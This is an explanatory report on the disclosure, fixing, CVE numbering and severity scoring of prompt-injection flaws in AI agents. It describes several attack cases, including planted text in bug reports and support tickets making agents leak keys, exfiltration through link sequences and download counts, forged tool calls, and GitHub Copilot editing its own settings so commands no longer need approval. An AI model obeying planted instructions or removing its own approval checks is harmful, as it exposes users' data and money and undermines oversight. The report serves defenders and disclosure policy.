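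Anthropic's position was more consistent but not very helpful to users. A tool that reviews proposed code changes has to read text from the people proposing them, who may be strangers on a public project. A warning that the tool can't withstand hostile text leaves customers to work out when it is safe to use.

Another difficulty is that a company may pay no bounty for a flaw it says it already knew about, as happened with a data leak in Claude in July 2026. Anthropic let Claude's web-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so that planted text could not make it send private data to an address chosen by an attacker. Ayush Paul found that the tool would also follow links inside pages it had already fetched. He built a site where the sequence of links Claude followed spelled out information about the user, and he obtained the user's name, home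 city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following such links. It paid no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally.

Neither Paul nor anyone else outside Anthropic can check that claim. It is plausible, because the documentation for the developer version of the tool, which Willison quoted in September 2025, already listed addresses from earlier fetched pages among those the tool could open. It also warned of a remaining risk. But if Anthropic did know, users were exposed to a known problem for an unknown period. A vendor that rejects a report as a duplicate could give the researcher the date of its internal record, which would settle whether the finding was new and show how long the fix had been pending.

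### Finding who can fix it

Several organisations may each be able to stop the same hijack. In Comment and Control, the model's developer could train the model to resist planted instructions more often. The maker of the coding agent could stop the agent from running commands. GitHub could keep keys out of the environment where the agent works, and the customer could refuse to run the agent on text from strangers. Since each can point to something another could have done, they may all leave the problem unfixed.

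The key theft in Cursor involved an even longer chain. A stranger emailed a company's support desk, software turned the email into a ticket, a connector passed the ticket to Cursor, and the model followed the instructions in it. Each product did roughly what its maker designed it to do. Cursor's advice to connect only to trusted content was hard to follow, because that company's own ticket system contained text from anyone who wrote to support.

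Responsibility is clearer when one component skips a check. Manifold Security, which published one of the four July 2026 attacks that Constantin counted, found that any other browser extension could fake a user's click to start one of nine built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Claude could then read the user's email, documents and calendar. Anthropic's extension never checked whether a person had made the click, so Anthropic could fix the flaw on its own. Manifold rated the flaw high by default and critical for people who had turned on a mode called "Act without asking".

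The July attacks also involved ChatGPT's connections to outside services and the poisoning of agents' stored memory, according to Adversa AI. A vendor told only that "the AI was hijacked" would have little idea which team should receive the report. The researcher can help by naming the point where the hostile text entered, the tool that caused the harm and the permission that allowed it. The usual sign that a report has reached the wrong company is a reply in which the vendor recommends that someone else act but doesn't say whether it has passed the report on.

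### Choosing a fix

Vendors fix some reported attacks quickly and leave others unfixed for months. Superhuman, an email company, treated a leak of users' messages as an urgent incident and issued a fix. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* records that Anthropic fixed a prompt injection in Claude.ai before the researchers published it. But in late 2025 and early 2026, the security company Zenity reported hijacks of ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the hijacks could lead to account takeovers and unauthorised Amazon purchases, and they were still unpatched when Zenity published them in August 2026.

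Fixes differ in how long they take, how well they withstand a reworded attack and how much they inconvenience users. Vendors rarely publish how long a fix took, so the times given here are estimates based on the kind of work involved.

| Fix | Example | Speed | Resistance to variants | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | Salesforce corrected the list of sites from which its agent's interface could load images | Days to weeks | High for the path it closes | Usually little |
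| Removed permission | Anthropic stopped Claude's fetch tool from following links in fetched pages | Hours to days | High if the whole ability goes, low if the vendor blocks one command | Tasks that needed the ability |
| Added confirmation | A coding agent asks before it runs a command | Days | Moderate, because some actions escape the check | Time and attention |
| Input filter or protective prompt | Google added protective instructions to Gemini's prompt | Hours to days | Low | Some harmless requests, if the agent wrongly refuses them |
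| Retrained model | OpenAI updated the Atlas agent in December 2025 | Weeks | Moderate, and never complete | Possibly some performance on other tasks |
| Changed documentation | Anthropic added security advice for its review tool | Hours | None | Convenience, because they have to protect themselves |

Anthropic's response to Comment and Control shows that removing a permission can be a strong fix or a weak one. Anthropic blocked the one command the attack had used to find the keys. Guan points out that another command gives the same result, so an attacker would only have to change the text. He recommends an allowlist, which names the few things an agent may do and forbids the rest. A review agent that only needs to read code then could not run commands, whatever a stranger wrote to it.

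Allowlists are safer than lists of forbidden commands, but each entry can be a weakness. Salesforce had left an expired domain on its list, and researchers registered it and received the data. Superhuman allowed images from a Google address where anyone can create a form that stores what it receives. Antigravity's default list included a site built to record incoming requests. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could contact Anthropic's own servers, so researchers had it upload the user's files there with the attacker's account key. In all four cases, the vendor trusted an address without considering who else could receive data through it.

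Requiring users to confirm an agent's actions has similar gaps. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent email the user's own inbox without approval, but a message could contain an image from an outside server, and opening the message could send data to an attacker. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, showed that GitHub Copilot could edit its own settings so that later commands no longer needed approval. GitHub could fix that by protecting the settings file, but it would be much harder to stop people from approving requests without reading them when they get dozens a day.

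Google's protective instructions are the weakest of the technical fixes in Comment and Control. They rely on the model to resist hostile text, which it can't do reliably, and they leave the agent with the same tools. Guan told SecurityWeek that the threat had not changed. The instructions are still a reasonable first response, because Google could add them quickly and they may stop crude copies of the published attack, but they become a problem if Google then treats the report as finished.

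GitHub's longer-term security roadmap, published in March 2026, includes tighter limits on which jobs can use a key and a firewall on outgoing traffic, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. These measures would reduce what a hijacked agent could steal or send, even if the model still followed planted text. Willison argues that the only reliable protection against data theft is to remove one of the three things the attack needs: private data, text from strangers, or a way to send data out. He usually finds the last easiest to remove.

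Vulnerabilities can stay open because fixing them would make a product much less useful. In August 2025 Rehberger published a report a day on agents, and by the middle of the month he had covered ten products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, Devin and Google's Jules. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, notes that vendors had fixed some of the problems but left many open after 90 or 120 days' notice. It seemed to him that the unfixed problems were mostly those where a fix would have made the tool much less valuable. For example, an asynchronous coding agent that can't reach the internet can't download the software it needs.

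### Retesting and publishing

A vendor that reruns the original attack after a fix may learn only that it has blocked the original wording. To test the fix, staff need to try variants of the attack and other commands that reach the same data, and run each one repeatedly. Even if an attack fails 60 times in a row, its true success rate could still be nearly 5%. Later model updates can also undo the fix, so a vendor should keep reported attacks in a permanent test set and run them before each release.

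Fixes that remove an ability are easier to retest, which is a reason to prefer them apart from their strength. For example, the software around the model enforces the rule that Claude's fetch tool rejects links from fetched pages. Engineers can therefore test the rule as they would test any other program, without estimating how often the model might break it.

Outsiders can rarely tell how thoroughly a vendor retested a fix. Guan did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's change, so he based his view that the attack still works in principle on the tools that remain available. A company could ask the original researcher to try again and pay separately for a successful bypass. The researcher already understands the attack and has a reason to test the fix harder than the team that wrote it.

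Guan, the researcher who reported the Comment and Control flaw, also made it public. None of the three vendors issued an advisory or assigned a CVE number, and The Next Web points out that people using older versions might never learn they were exposed. Guan published his account about six months after reporting the flaw to Anthropic. For most of that time, Anthropic had already confirmed the flaw, paid for it and rated it critical.

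Rehberger's deadlines are one way to deal with this kind of silence. He gave vendors 90 or 120 days and then published whether or not they had acted, reasoning that users could then protect themselves. Publishing before a fix also helps attackers find the vulnerability. But if the vendor has decided not to fix it, waiting longer would only keep users uninformed.

### A common system for reporting flaws

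Guan's team had to find the same weakness in each product and report it to each company separately. *Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper by 34 authors from security, machine learning, law and policy, proposes a system for sharing such reports more widely. The system would combine a standard report, programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a body to pass reports on.

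The standard form identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies the flaw violates. It also has tags to help staff decide which reports to handle first. For flaws in a model's output, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* recommends including statistics on how often the unwanted result appears. Those statistics would have been useful to the GitHub staff who could not reproduce the Copilot attack.

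Researchers' legal protection is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue or ban them for testing in good faith. Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which can deter honest researchers. Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher broke their published testing rules. They also want companies to accept anonymous reports and to cover safety problems as well as conventional security flaws.

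A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone it might affect, including model developers, application makers, hosting services and government agencies, then release it to the public after a delay. Such a centre could help because flaws often transfer from one AI system to another, while a researcher may know only one of the companies concerned. With a centre in place, Google and GitHub could have learned of Comment and Control in October 2025, when Anthropic did.

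Companies have made the most progress on the scope of their programmes, as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty shows. SecurityWeek lists Lindsey Cerkovnik as Anthropic's new Head of Vulnerability Disclosure and Security Community. In Comment and Control, Guan's reports to Anthropic and GitHub went through HackerOne, and the Google report went to Google's own programme. These were all separate cases, and none went through a route shared between the companies.

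Each part of the proposal has drawbacks. Frequency statistics take time and money to collect. Rehberger spent $500 of his own money testing Devin, five times what Anthropic paid Guan. If the form were compulsory, an ordinary user who saw an agent do something alarming once might give up halfway through. The statistics should therefore be optional for the first report, and the vendor should do the repeated runs.

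A safe harbour protects a researcher only from the company that offers it. Guan attacked Anthropic's and Google's agents on a platform owned by GitHub, so a promise from Anthropic alone would not have covered everything he did. A company also can't easily tell a careful tester from a thief who claims good faith after getting caught. Clear rules help, for example by requiring researchers to use their own accounts and to stop once they have shown they could reach someone else's data.

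The centre is the hardest part to judge. Its descriptions of many unfixed flaws would make it a tempting target for attackers, and each additional recipient could leak a report. Longpre and Appel accept that reporting a transferable flaw before a fix exists can increase the risk, and want the centre to set suitable delays for sensitive cases. Whether it could do so depends on how long anyone can still keep a flaw secret.

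### How long to keep a flaw secret

An embargo is the period in which people who know of a flaw keep it secret so the vendor can fix it. Ninety days has been a common limit. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues that AI tools have overturned the assumptions behind this limit. One is that the reporter is probably the only person who has found the flaw, and another is that attackers need days or weeks to turn a published fix into an attack.

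Anand gives examples from 2026. He reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free, and was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also used a language model to help turn a published fix for React, a popular web framework, into a working attack in 30 minutes. His other example is Hyunwoo Kim, who tried to arrange a five-day embargo with Linux distributors for a serious flaw. Outsiders published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

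His shop example allows a rough estimate of the risk of waiting. Eleven reports in six weeks is about one new finder every four days. If one finder in twenty is a criminal and finders arrive at a steady rate, the chance that a criminal finds the flaw is about 8% over a seven-day embargo and about 67% over 90 days. Nobody knows the true share of criminals, and discoveries made with AI tools tend to come in waves. But the estimate shows that an otherwise tolerable wait becomes dangerous when people keep finding the same flaw.

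Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically how a fix can be turned into an attack. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* covers flaws that vendors have disclosed and patched but that remain open on devices without the update. The researchers gave their Mythos Preview model patches for 18 flaws in Firefox and 21 in Windows. According to Hive Security, the model wrote programs that triggered 32 of the 39 flaws and developed 16 of them into full attacks.

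SecurityWeek reports that the model triggered one Firefox flaw in eight minutes. The first Windows result took 31 minutes, and attacks cost less than $2,000 each in model usage, according to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's conclusion that one person can now turn a month of patches into attacks "in a single afternoon". Anthropic did not test whether the model could find victims, deliver the attack or avoid detection, so the result applies to only one stage of a real intrusion, though that stage used to require scarce expertise.

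Evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, saw probes against a website about ten minutes after developers shared a fix for discussion. He had thought it reasonable to release a fix within a week or two. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as finding that his own AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned. When Claude Fable refused the task, he used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The probes may all have failed, but they came long before most users could have installed the fix.

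Some maintainers now doubt that embargoes are worth the trouble. In an April post to a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, which would make secrecy pointless. A day later, Stanley (2026) countered that public AI services are slow and expensive, and that someone with enough time and money can find any flaw. He decided to avoid embargoes unless they are necessary and to take care when using public AI services to write fixes or advisories for secret flaws.

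This evidence comes from ordinary software, and agents differ from it in relevant ways. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can change it for everyone without publishing the change, so attackers have no patch to study. Secrecy can therefore still protect users of a hosted agent while engineers work on a fix. It protects them less if the attack is easy to describe. Prompt injection uses ordinary language, so someone who hears that an agent will reveal its keys when a bug report contains the right request already knows most of the attack.

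Parts of many agents are also public. Anthropic fixed Comment and Control by changing the review tool's published code, and the change named the blocked command. Anyone watching the code could have worked out what the company was worried about, while customers who waited for an advisory heard nothing. When a fix is visible, the vendor should publish the warning with it, because attackers are more likely than users to learn of the problem from the code.

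Researchers should not publish every flaw immediately, because attacks on ordinary flaws can increase enormously after disclosure, and users of an agent with no fix may have no defence except to stop using it. A shorter embargo helps only if the vendor works faster. The Linux kernel's security team starts the embargo period only once a fix exists. It normally releases the fix right away, but allows a delay of up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that others can test and distribute it.

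A similar rule could work for agents, with an additional deadline for vendors that never produce a fix. For a hosted agent, a few weeks should be enough to remove a dangerous permission, even if retraining the model takes longer. If users can protect themselves by changing a setting, the vendor should tell them how as soon as it confirms the attack, without publishing the attack text. If the vendor decides that the behaviour is intended, the embargo should end that day.

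## Giving flaws an identifier and warning users

Once an embargo ends, users need to learn that the flaw exists and whether it affects them. For ordinary software, the warning usually includes a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which lets vendors, customers and scanning tools identify the flaw unambiguously. The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE programme and the US cybersecurity agency CISA funds it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

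### Who assigns a number

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers within a set scope. The CVE programme had 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026. Many are software makers that number flaws in their own products, and others are researchers, national response teams or bug bounty platforms.

The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign the flaw a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If so, it has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to have another CNA assign the number.

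A maker therefore can't keep a public flaw off the list by ignoring it. For example, a researcher could still request a number for Comment and Control under these rules. Makers have more control while a flaw is secret. If a maker denies that there is a vulnerability, anyone who wants a number has to go through a dispute procedure.

### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A flaw that causes an agent to forward a user's tax documents to a stranger clearly meets this definition. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) may not decide whether to assign an identifier solely because a product uses AI. They should assign one whether or not a fix exists, and also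 if they still can't decide after a reasonable effort.

Other rules give vendors room to refuse an identifier. CNAs should not normally count a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" defence as a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific bug. Most filters for planted text are inherently imperfect, so a new wording that gets past one may not qualify.

CNAs may also exclude default settings whose risks are well documented and widely known. Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its code-review tool that the tool can't withstand hostile text, and a vendor could try to use a similar warning to claim this exception. That would be a weak argument for a consumer product, because few users know what prompt injection is. The same rules advise CNAs to treat a default setting with surprising security effects as a vulnerability.

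### What a record contains

A CVE record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to another public source. It should also give the fixed versions. A severity score is optional.

The rules apply to services that the vendor hosts and updates. CNAs should disclose a flaw and assign it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess their own risk. If the affected products are available only as hosted services, the record must include the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". The CNA can identify the affected product by date as well as by version, which suits services that change without any action by their users.

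However, disclosure is only recommended in this case, and CNAs must not assign an identifier to a flaw that nobody has published or intends to publish. A vendor therefore breaks no binding rule if it quietly fixes a hosted agent before outsiders learn of the flaw.

### Four records for agents

| CVE number | Agent | Affected versions | Assigned by | Record published | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
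| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot | Visual Studio 2022, from 17.14.0 to before 17.14.12 | Microsoft | 12 August 2025 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-25253 | OpenClaw | Before 2026.1.29 | MITRE | 1 February 2026 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-54316 | Claude Code | From 0.2.54 to before 2.1.163 | GitHub | 23 June 2026 | 6.0 |
| CVE-2026-12537 | Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action | Before 0.39.1 (CLI) and 0.1.22 (Action) | Google Cloud | 24 June 2026 | 10.0 |

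OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), older versions took a connection address from a web link, connected to it without asking the user and sent an access token. According to GitLab's advisory database, an attacker with the token could loosen the agent's restrictions and run commands on the victim's machine. The attack worked even when the agent accepted connections only from its own machine, because the victim's browser opened the outgoing connection. The flaw doesn't depend on manipulating a language model, so the CVE system could handle it like any other software flaw.

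The flaw in Claude Code did depend on planted text. Anthropic had let the agent open any page on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, without asking the user. An attacker's text could make the agent request chosen files from the attacker's pages there. Hugging Face counts downloads, so the attacker could read private data from the pattern of counts, according to the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026). Versions 2.1.163 and later were safe from this attack, and users could check which version they had.

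Gemini CLI had two problems when it ran unattended. It trusted whatever folder it was working in, so a malicious settings file in a stranger's code could run commands on the machine. It also ignored the user's list of allowed commands in a mode called "yolo", so planted text could make it run commands that weren't on the list. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory in a database of open-source flaws, tells users to review their automated jobs and choose whether to trust each folder. Google's GitHub Action fetches the latest Gemini CLI by default, but customers who had pinned an older version had to upgrade it themselves, so a public warning was essential.

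Google published that advisory on 24 April. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) followed two months later, so a company whose scanner relied on CVE numbers would have learned of the flaw late. The record also describes only the malicious settings file and omits the ignored list of commands. The Claude Code record came only six days after its advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates to 17 June.

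The Copilot record, which covers Rehberger's finding that Copilot could edit its own settings, is the hardest to use. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) has Copilot in its title but lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, so a company searching the affected products for Copilot would find nothing. Microsoft classified the flaw as command injection, and the term "prompt injection" appears only in the web address of a linked article.

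None of the four records uses the CWE category for prompt injection, although planted text can trigger at least the Copilot and Claude Code flaws. Other records do use it, including one listed in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, for a flaw in GitLab, a code-hosting product, that let an attacker extract a private discussion through prompt injection. Counting the records in that category would therefore undercount attacks on agents. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used several AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain and those about attacks on AI.

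### Five assumptions

Vendors and customers usually assume five things about a flaw with a CVE number. Each holds for some agents and fails for others.

| Assumption | An agent it fits | An agent it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is in a named product and version | Claude Code before 2.1.163 | A hosted agent whose model the lab replaces without announcing it |
| The fault is repeatable | OpenClaw, which sent its token when a user opened the link | An email assistant that follows planted text one time in twenty |
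| One owner is responsible | Claude Code, because Anthropic chose its trusted sites | Agents built on six different frameworks that all accept forged tool calls |
| A patch removes the flaw | OpenClaw 2026.1.29 | ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI can retrain to resist more attacks but not all |
| Users must install the patch | Gemini CLI, for customers who had pinned an old version | Kiro Web, which Amazon changed for every customer |

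#### A named product and version

Product names can cause confusion even for installed agents. OpenClaw had also been called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and its software package was still named clawdbot when MITRE published the record. A bigger problem is that the version number describes only part of the agent. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, but the model that chooses its actions runs on a server. Anthropic could change the model and make the agent easier or harder to hijack without changing the version number on the user's machine.

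This hardly matters for the Hugging Face flaw, because the fix narrowed what the program would open without asking. But if a fix were a better model, users couldn't tell from a version range whether they were affected, so the record would need to include the model's name and the dates when the lab ran it.

Silent changes can also create flaws. Suppose a lab swaps the model behind a hosted agent on a Tuesday, and the new model is more easily fooled by text in calendar invites. No one issues an advisory because no one has reported the flaw, and customers have no version number to compare. A dated public log of model changes would at least let a customer connect a strange payment on Wednesday with Tuesday's change. Developers who can pin their application to a fixed model version are better off, because a CVE record can name that version.

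#### A repeatable fault and a complete patch

The CVE rules don't require an attack to work every time. A CNA needs reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, and 30 successes in 100 runs would surely be enough. The demand for a repeatable fault comes mostly from the habits of the staff who check reports, as when GitHub closed the Copilot report in Comment and Control.

The list of fixed versions is harder to fill in. If a vendor cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 5%, it has to decide whether to call the new version fixed. The CVE rules let a CNA, an organization that assigns CVE numbers, treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability and either assign a new number or keep the old one. A customer who sees only "fixed" could reasonably give the agent more freedom than it should have. A record for this kind of flaw should give the success rates before and after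 the fix and the number of runs used to measure them.

#### One owner

Many agents have the same weakness even though their code differs. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) describes an attack in which planted text contains a complete tool command and asks the model to repeat it. The software around the model recognises the format and runs the command as if the model had chosen it. The researchers reproduced this in six frameworks for building agents, including ones from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested 273 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that give agents tools, and found 253 flaws in 118 of them.

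Under the CVE rules, products that share vulnerable code share one CVE number, and products that don't share it should get separate numbers. But when products inherit a problem from something they all use, one number covers them all unless there is a secure way to use it. If there is, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number.

It isn't clear how this rule applies to prompt injection. One could argue that there is no secure way to let a language model read strangers' text, because it can't reliably separate instructions from data. Every affected agent would then share a single CVE number, which would help nobody decide what to do. But a developer can use a model securely by withholding the tools that would make a hijack harmful. On that reading, each agent that has those tools without adequate limits gets its own number. CNAs should assign separate numbers when they are unsure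 whether a secure way exists. This is also more useful, because each record names a product whose maker can act on it, though it could mean thousands of new records.

### The CVE Program's work on AI

*No CVE No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran, argues that the lack of identifiers for AI problems slows down fixes. It reports that the CVE Program set up an AI Working Group in August 2024. In December, a member of the programme's board urged it to define limits for AI flaws before outside organisations did (CVE Program, 2024). The group then surveyed its members on when they would assign a CVE number, and the results were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025).

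By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. It covered prompt injection and deserialisation bugs, in which a malicious model file runs an attacker's code when a program loads it. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group told the board that most problems arise in the applications built around models, not in the models themselves. The board was still discussing whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

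The four records support the group's view, since each vendor fixed its flaw by changing an application. But vendors have more reason to publish flaws they can fix this way, because they can name a fixed version. Hijacks that only a better model could prevent are less likely to be listed, so the list can't show how common they are.

In 2026 the CVE Program turned much of its attention to flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. In April, Lindsey Cerkovnik, then at CISA and later at Anthropic, said AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading labs act as researcher CNAs for an initial six months. A lab may not assign a CVE number if the product's maker is a CNA. Otherwise it must contact the maker, and may assign a number after 72 hours if no other CNA has. It must also supply reproducible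 evidence and have people check the findings.

The pilot's requirements are about contacting other suppliers and offering them fixes, so they make little sense for flaws in a lab's own agent. One sentence in the pilot document could be read as covering such agents, since it refers to research on "frontier labs' products and applications". A lab that wants to assign identifiers to flaws in its own agent needs the ordinary supplier role, which Google and Microsoft already have.

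A public forum on 30 July 2026 had the same focus. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for it. Notes from the CVE Program (2026) describe sessions on the volume of reports, duplicates, false findings and exhausted maintainers. Some participants said the number of reports had grown tenfold. The notes mention prompt attacks only in a list of new risks raised by some respondents.

### A hundred thousand records

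The programme published 48,171 records in 2025. In April 2026 Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, forecast 70,135 for the year, an increase of 45.6%. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had already counted 100,222 by the afternoon of 13 November, while another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning. *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) still gave the figure as 100,000 on 25 November.

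VulnCheck's count is 43% above Gamblin's forecast, with almost seven weeks of the year left. The programme was publishing about 174 records a day in mid-April, and averaged roughly 370 a day between then and mid-November. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Anthropic's Glasswing project accounts for only 442 records, or about 0.5% of the total.

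Gamblin told the July forum that CVE is a naming system and that a longer list doesn't mean greater danger. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit a steady share of the flaws, about 1.4%. But if the total doubles, so does the number of exploited flaws, and people have to look through twice as many records to find them.

The strain may affect makers of open-source agents more than large vendors. Small projects are seldom CNAs, so their flaws may go to a CNA of last resort, either MITRE or CISA. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that these organisations often must decide with incomplete information and that their queues are growing. OpenClaw received its CVE number from MITRE in February, before most of the year's increase.

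### Why CVSS says little about an agent

CVSS is meant to help people decide which flaws to fix first. Its base score comes from a few questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether the victim has to do something, and how badly the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The Copilot and OpenClaw flaws show how much can depend on one answer. Microsoft and MITRE scored them with CVSS 3.1 and gave the same answers except that Microsoft called its attack local and MITRE called its own a network attack. For flaws of this kind the score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place:

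- OpenClaw: 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708, which becomes 8.8
- Copilot: 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708, which becomes 7.8

By convention, an attack counts as local if the victim has to open a malicious file, even when the file came from the internet. But an agent may open such files routinely, so the lower score for Copilot may lead customers to underestimate the risk.

None of the CVSS questions covers what the agent is allowed to do. The Claude Code flaw scored 6.0, with a high loss of confidentiality on the affected system and no effect on any other. Yet an attacker could steal environment variables, where developers often keep keys to other systems. A student's laptop may hold nothing worth taking, but the same attack on a company's build server could expose the key to a customer database. Customers can adjust a CVSS score to their own circumstances, but the adjustments are coarse and can't account for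 a spending limit or for an attack that works one time in twenty.

Experts also disagree about the basic scores. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives the Claude Code flaw 5.3 under an older version of CVSS. Google's advisory for Gemini CLI had a score of 10.0 under CVSS 3.1, while *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists 7.8 under version 3 for the corresponding CVE. Models may make this disagreement worse. Erick Galinkin of Nvidia told the July forum that AI-assisted reports can exaggerate severity, especially when someone asks a model for a score instead of having it answer the scoring questions one at a time.

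### Alternatives to a severity score

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends prioritizing vulnerabilities by evidence of exploitation, exposure of the affected systems and business impact. Several systems already supply part of this information.

EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-12537* gives the Gemini CLI flaw a probability of 0.001, which places it near the bottom of all flaws despite its severity score of 10.0. Both numbers could be right, since the severity score measures how much damage an attack would do, not how likely one is. But EPSS is trained on detected attacks, and few people yet monitor for attacks on agents, so a low estimate may partly reflect missing data.

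CISA also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It added 324 flaws to the list between the start of 2026 and 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). An entry is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but it comes after someone has been attacked. A victim or investigator must also recognise what happened, which is difficult when the agent used its ordinary tools.

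SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, leads to a decision, such as whether to act at once or wait for the next regular update. In all four agent records, CISA has answered three SSVC questions: whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control the attack would give. CISA judged the attack automatable only for Gemini CLI. Customers then add what a successful attack would do to their own work. The CVE Program recommends SSVC to labs in its pilot.

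SSVC suits agents better than the other systems because the customer, who answers its questions, knows what the agent can reach. But customers also need details that advisories often omit. A vendor should state where the hostile text enters, which tool does the harm, which permissions the attack needs, how many times the attack was run, and how many of those runs succeeded. A customer could then ignore an attack that makes purchases if its agent has no payment tool, or switch the agent off the same day if it pays invoices unattended.

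### Whether to publish flaws in hosted agents

Vendors have a reasonable case for fixing hosted agents quietly. Customers have nothing to install, and another vulnerability record adds to an already very long list. Publishing may also help attackers. In a plan for handling critical flaws in widely used software, OpenAI wrote that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability" (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). OpenAI meant conventional flaws, such as two in the programming language PHP, but its warning applies strongly to prompt injection, where a partial fix may fail against a reworded attack. A vendor that publishes may also look less safe than a rival that doesn't.

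Customers can still act after a flaw is fixed, so the argument that they have nothing to do is the weakest of these. A fix prevents later thefts but doesn't recover a stolen key or payment. Customers who know the dates and the type of attack can search their logs, replace keys and dispute charges. Often only the customer can tell that the agent sent an email or made a purchase they didn't want. Customers may also decide to give the agent less access in future. Under the CVE rules, outsiders' need to assess their risk is a reason to publish.

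The length of the list is a small problem, because companies can use the tag for hosted services to filter those records out of their patching work. Large vendors have accepted giving identifiers to flaws in their cloud products. Google Cloud announced in 2024 that it would do so for critical flaws even when customers don't need to act, SecurityWeek reported. It modelled the policy on one Microsoft had introduced that June. Amazon did the same for an agent, publishing the Kiro Web flaw after fixing it.

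But Google Cloud's threshold would work badly for agents. The Claude Code flaw was rated medium, so a vendor that published only critical flaws would not disclose the same leak in a hosted product. Vendors should decide whether to publish based on what an attacker could have done. If a hijacked agent could have leaked private data, spent money or sent messages in a customer's name, the vendor should publish once the fix is in place, whatever the flaw's score. The notice should give the dates, the permissions involved and what to check, but it can leave out the attack text.

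Keeping a flaw secret is easier to defend while an attack still works, but some weaknesses will never be completely fixed. Giving each new wording of an attack its own CVE number would be pointless. For these weaknesses, a vendor could keep a public notice of the agent's measured success rates against known types of attack and update it each time the model changes.

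## Detecting attacks in usage data

A lab that runs an agent can search its usage data for attacks that nobody has reported, which advisories and CVE records don't cover. This is difficult because a hijacked agent uses the same tools as one that is working properly, and because hijacks are probably rare among millions of ordinary sessions.

### What a lab can record

| Record | Use in finding a hijack | Weakness |
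|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | Staff can compare the request with what the agent did | A broad request such as "deal with my email" fits almost any action |
| Pages, emails and files the agent read | They contain the planted text | They take up space and are often private |
| Tool calls | They include any payment, message or upload the user didn't request | Each call looks authorised when viewed alone |
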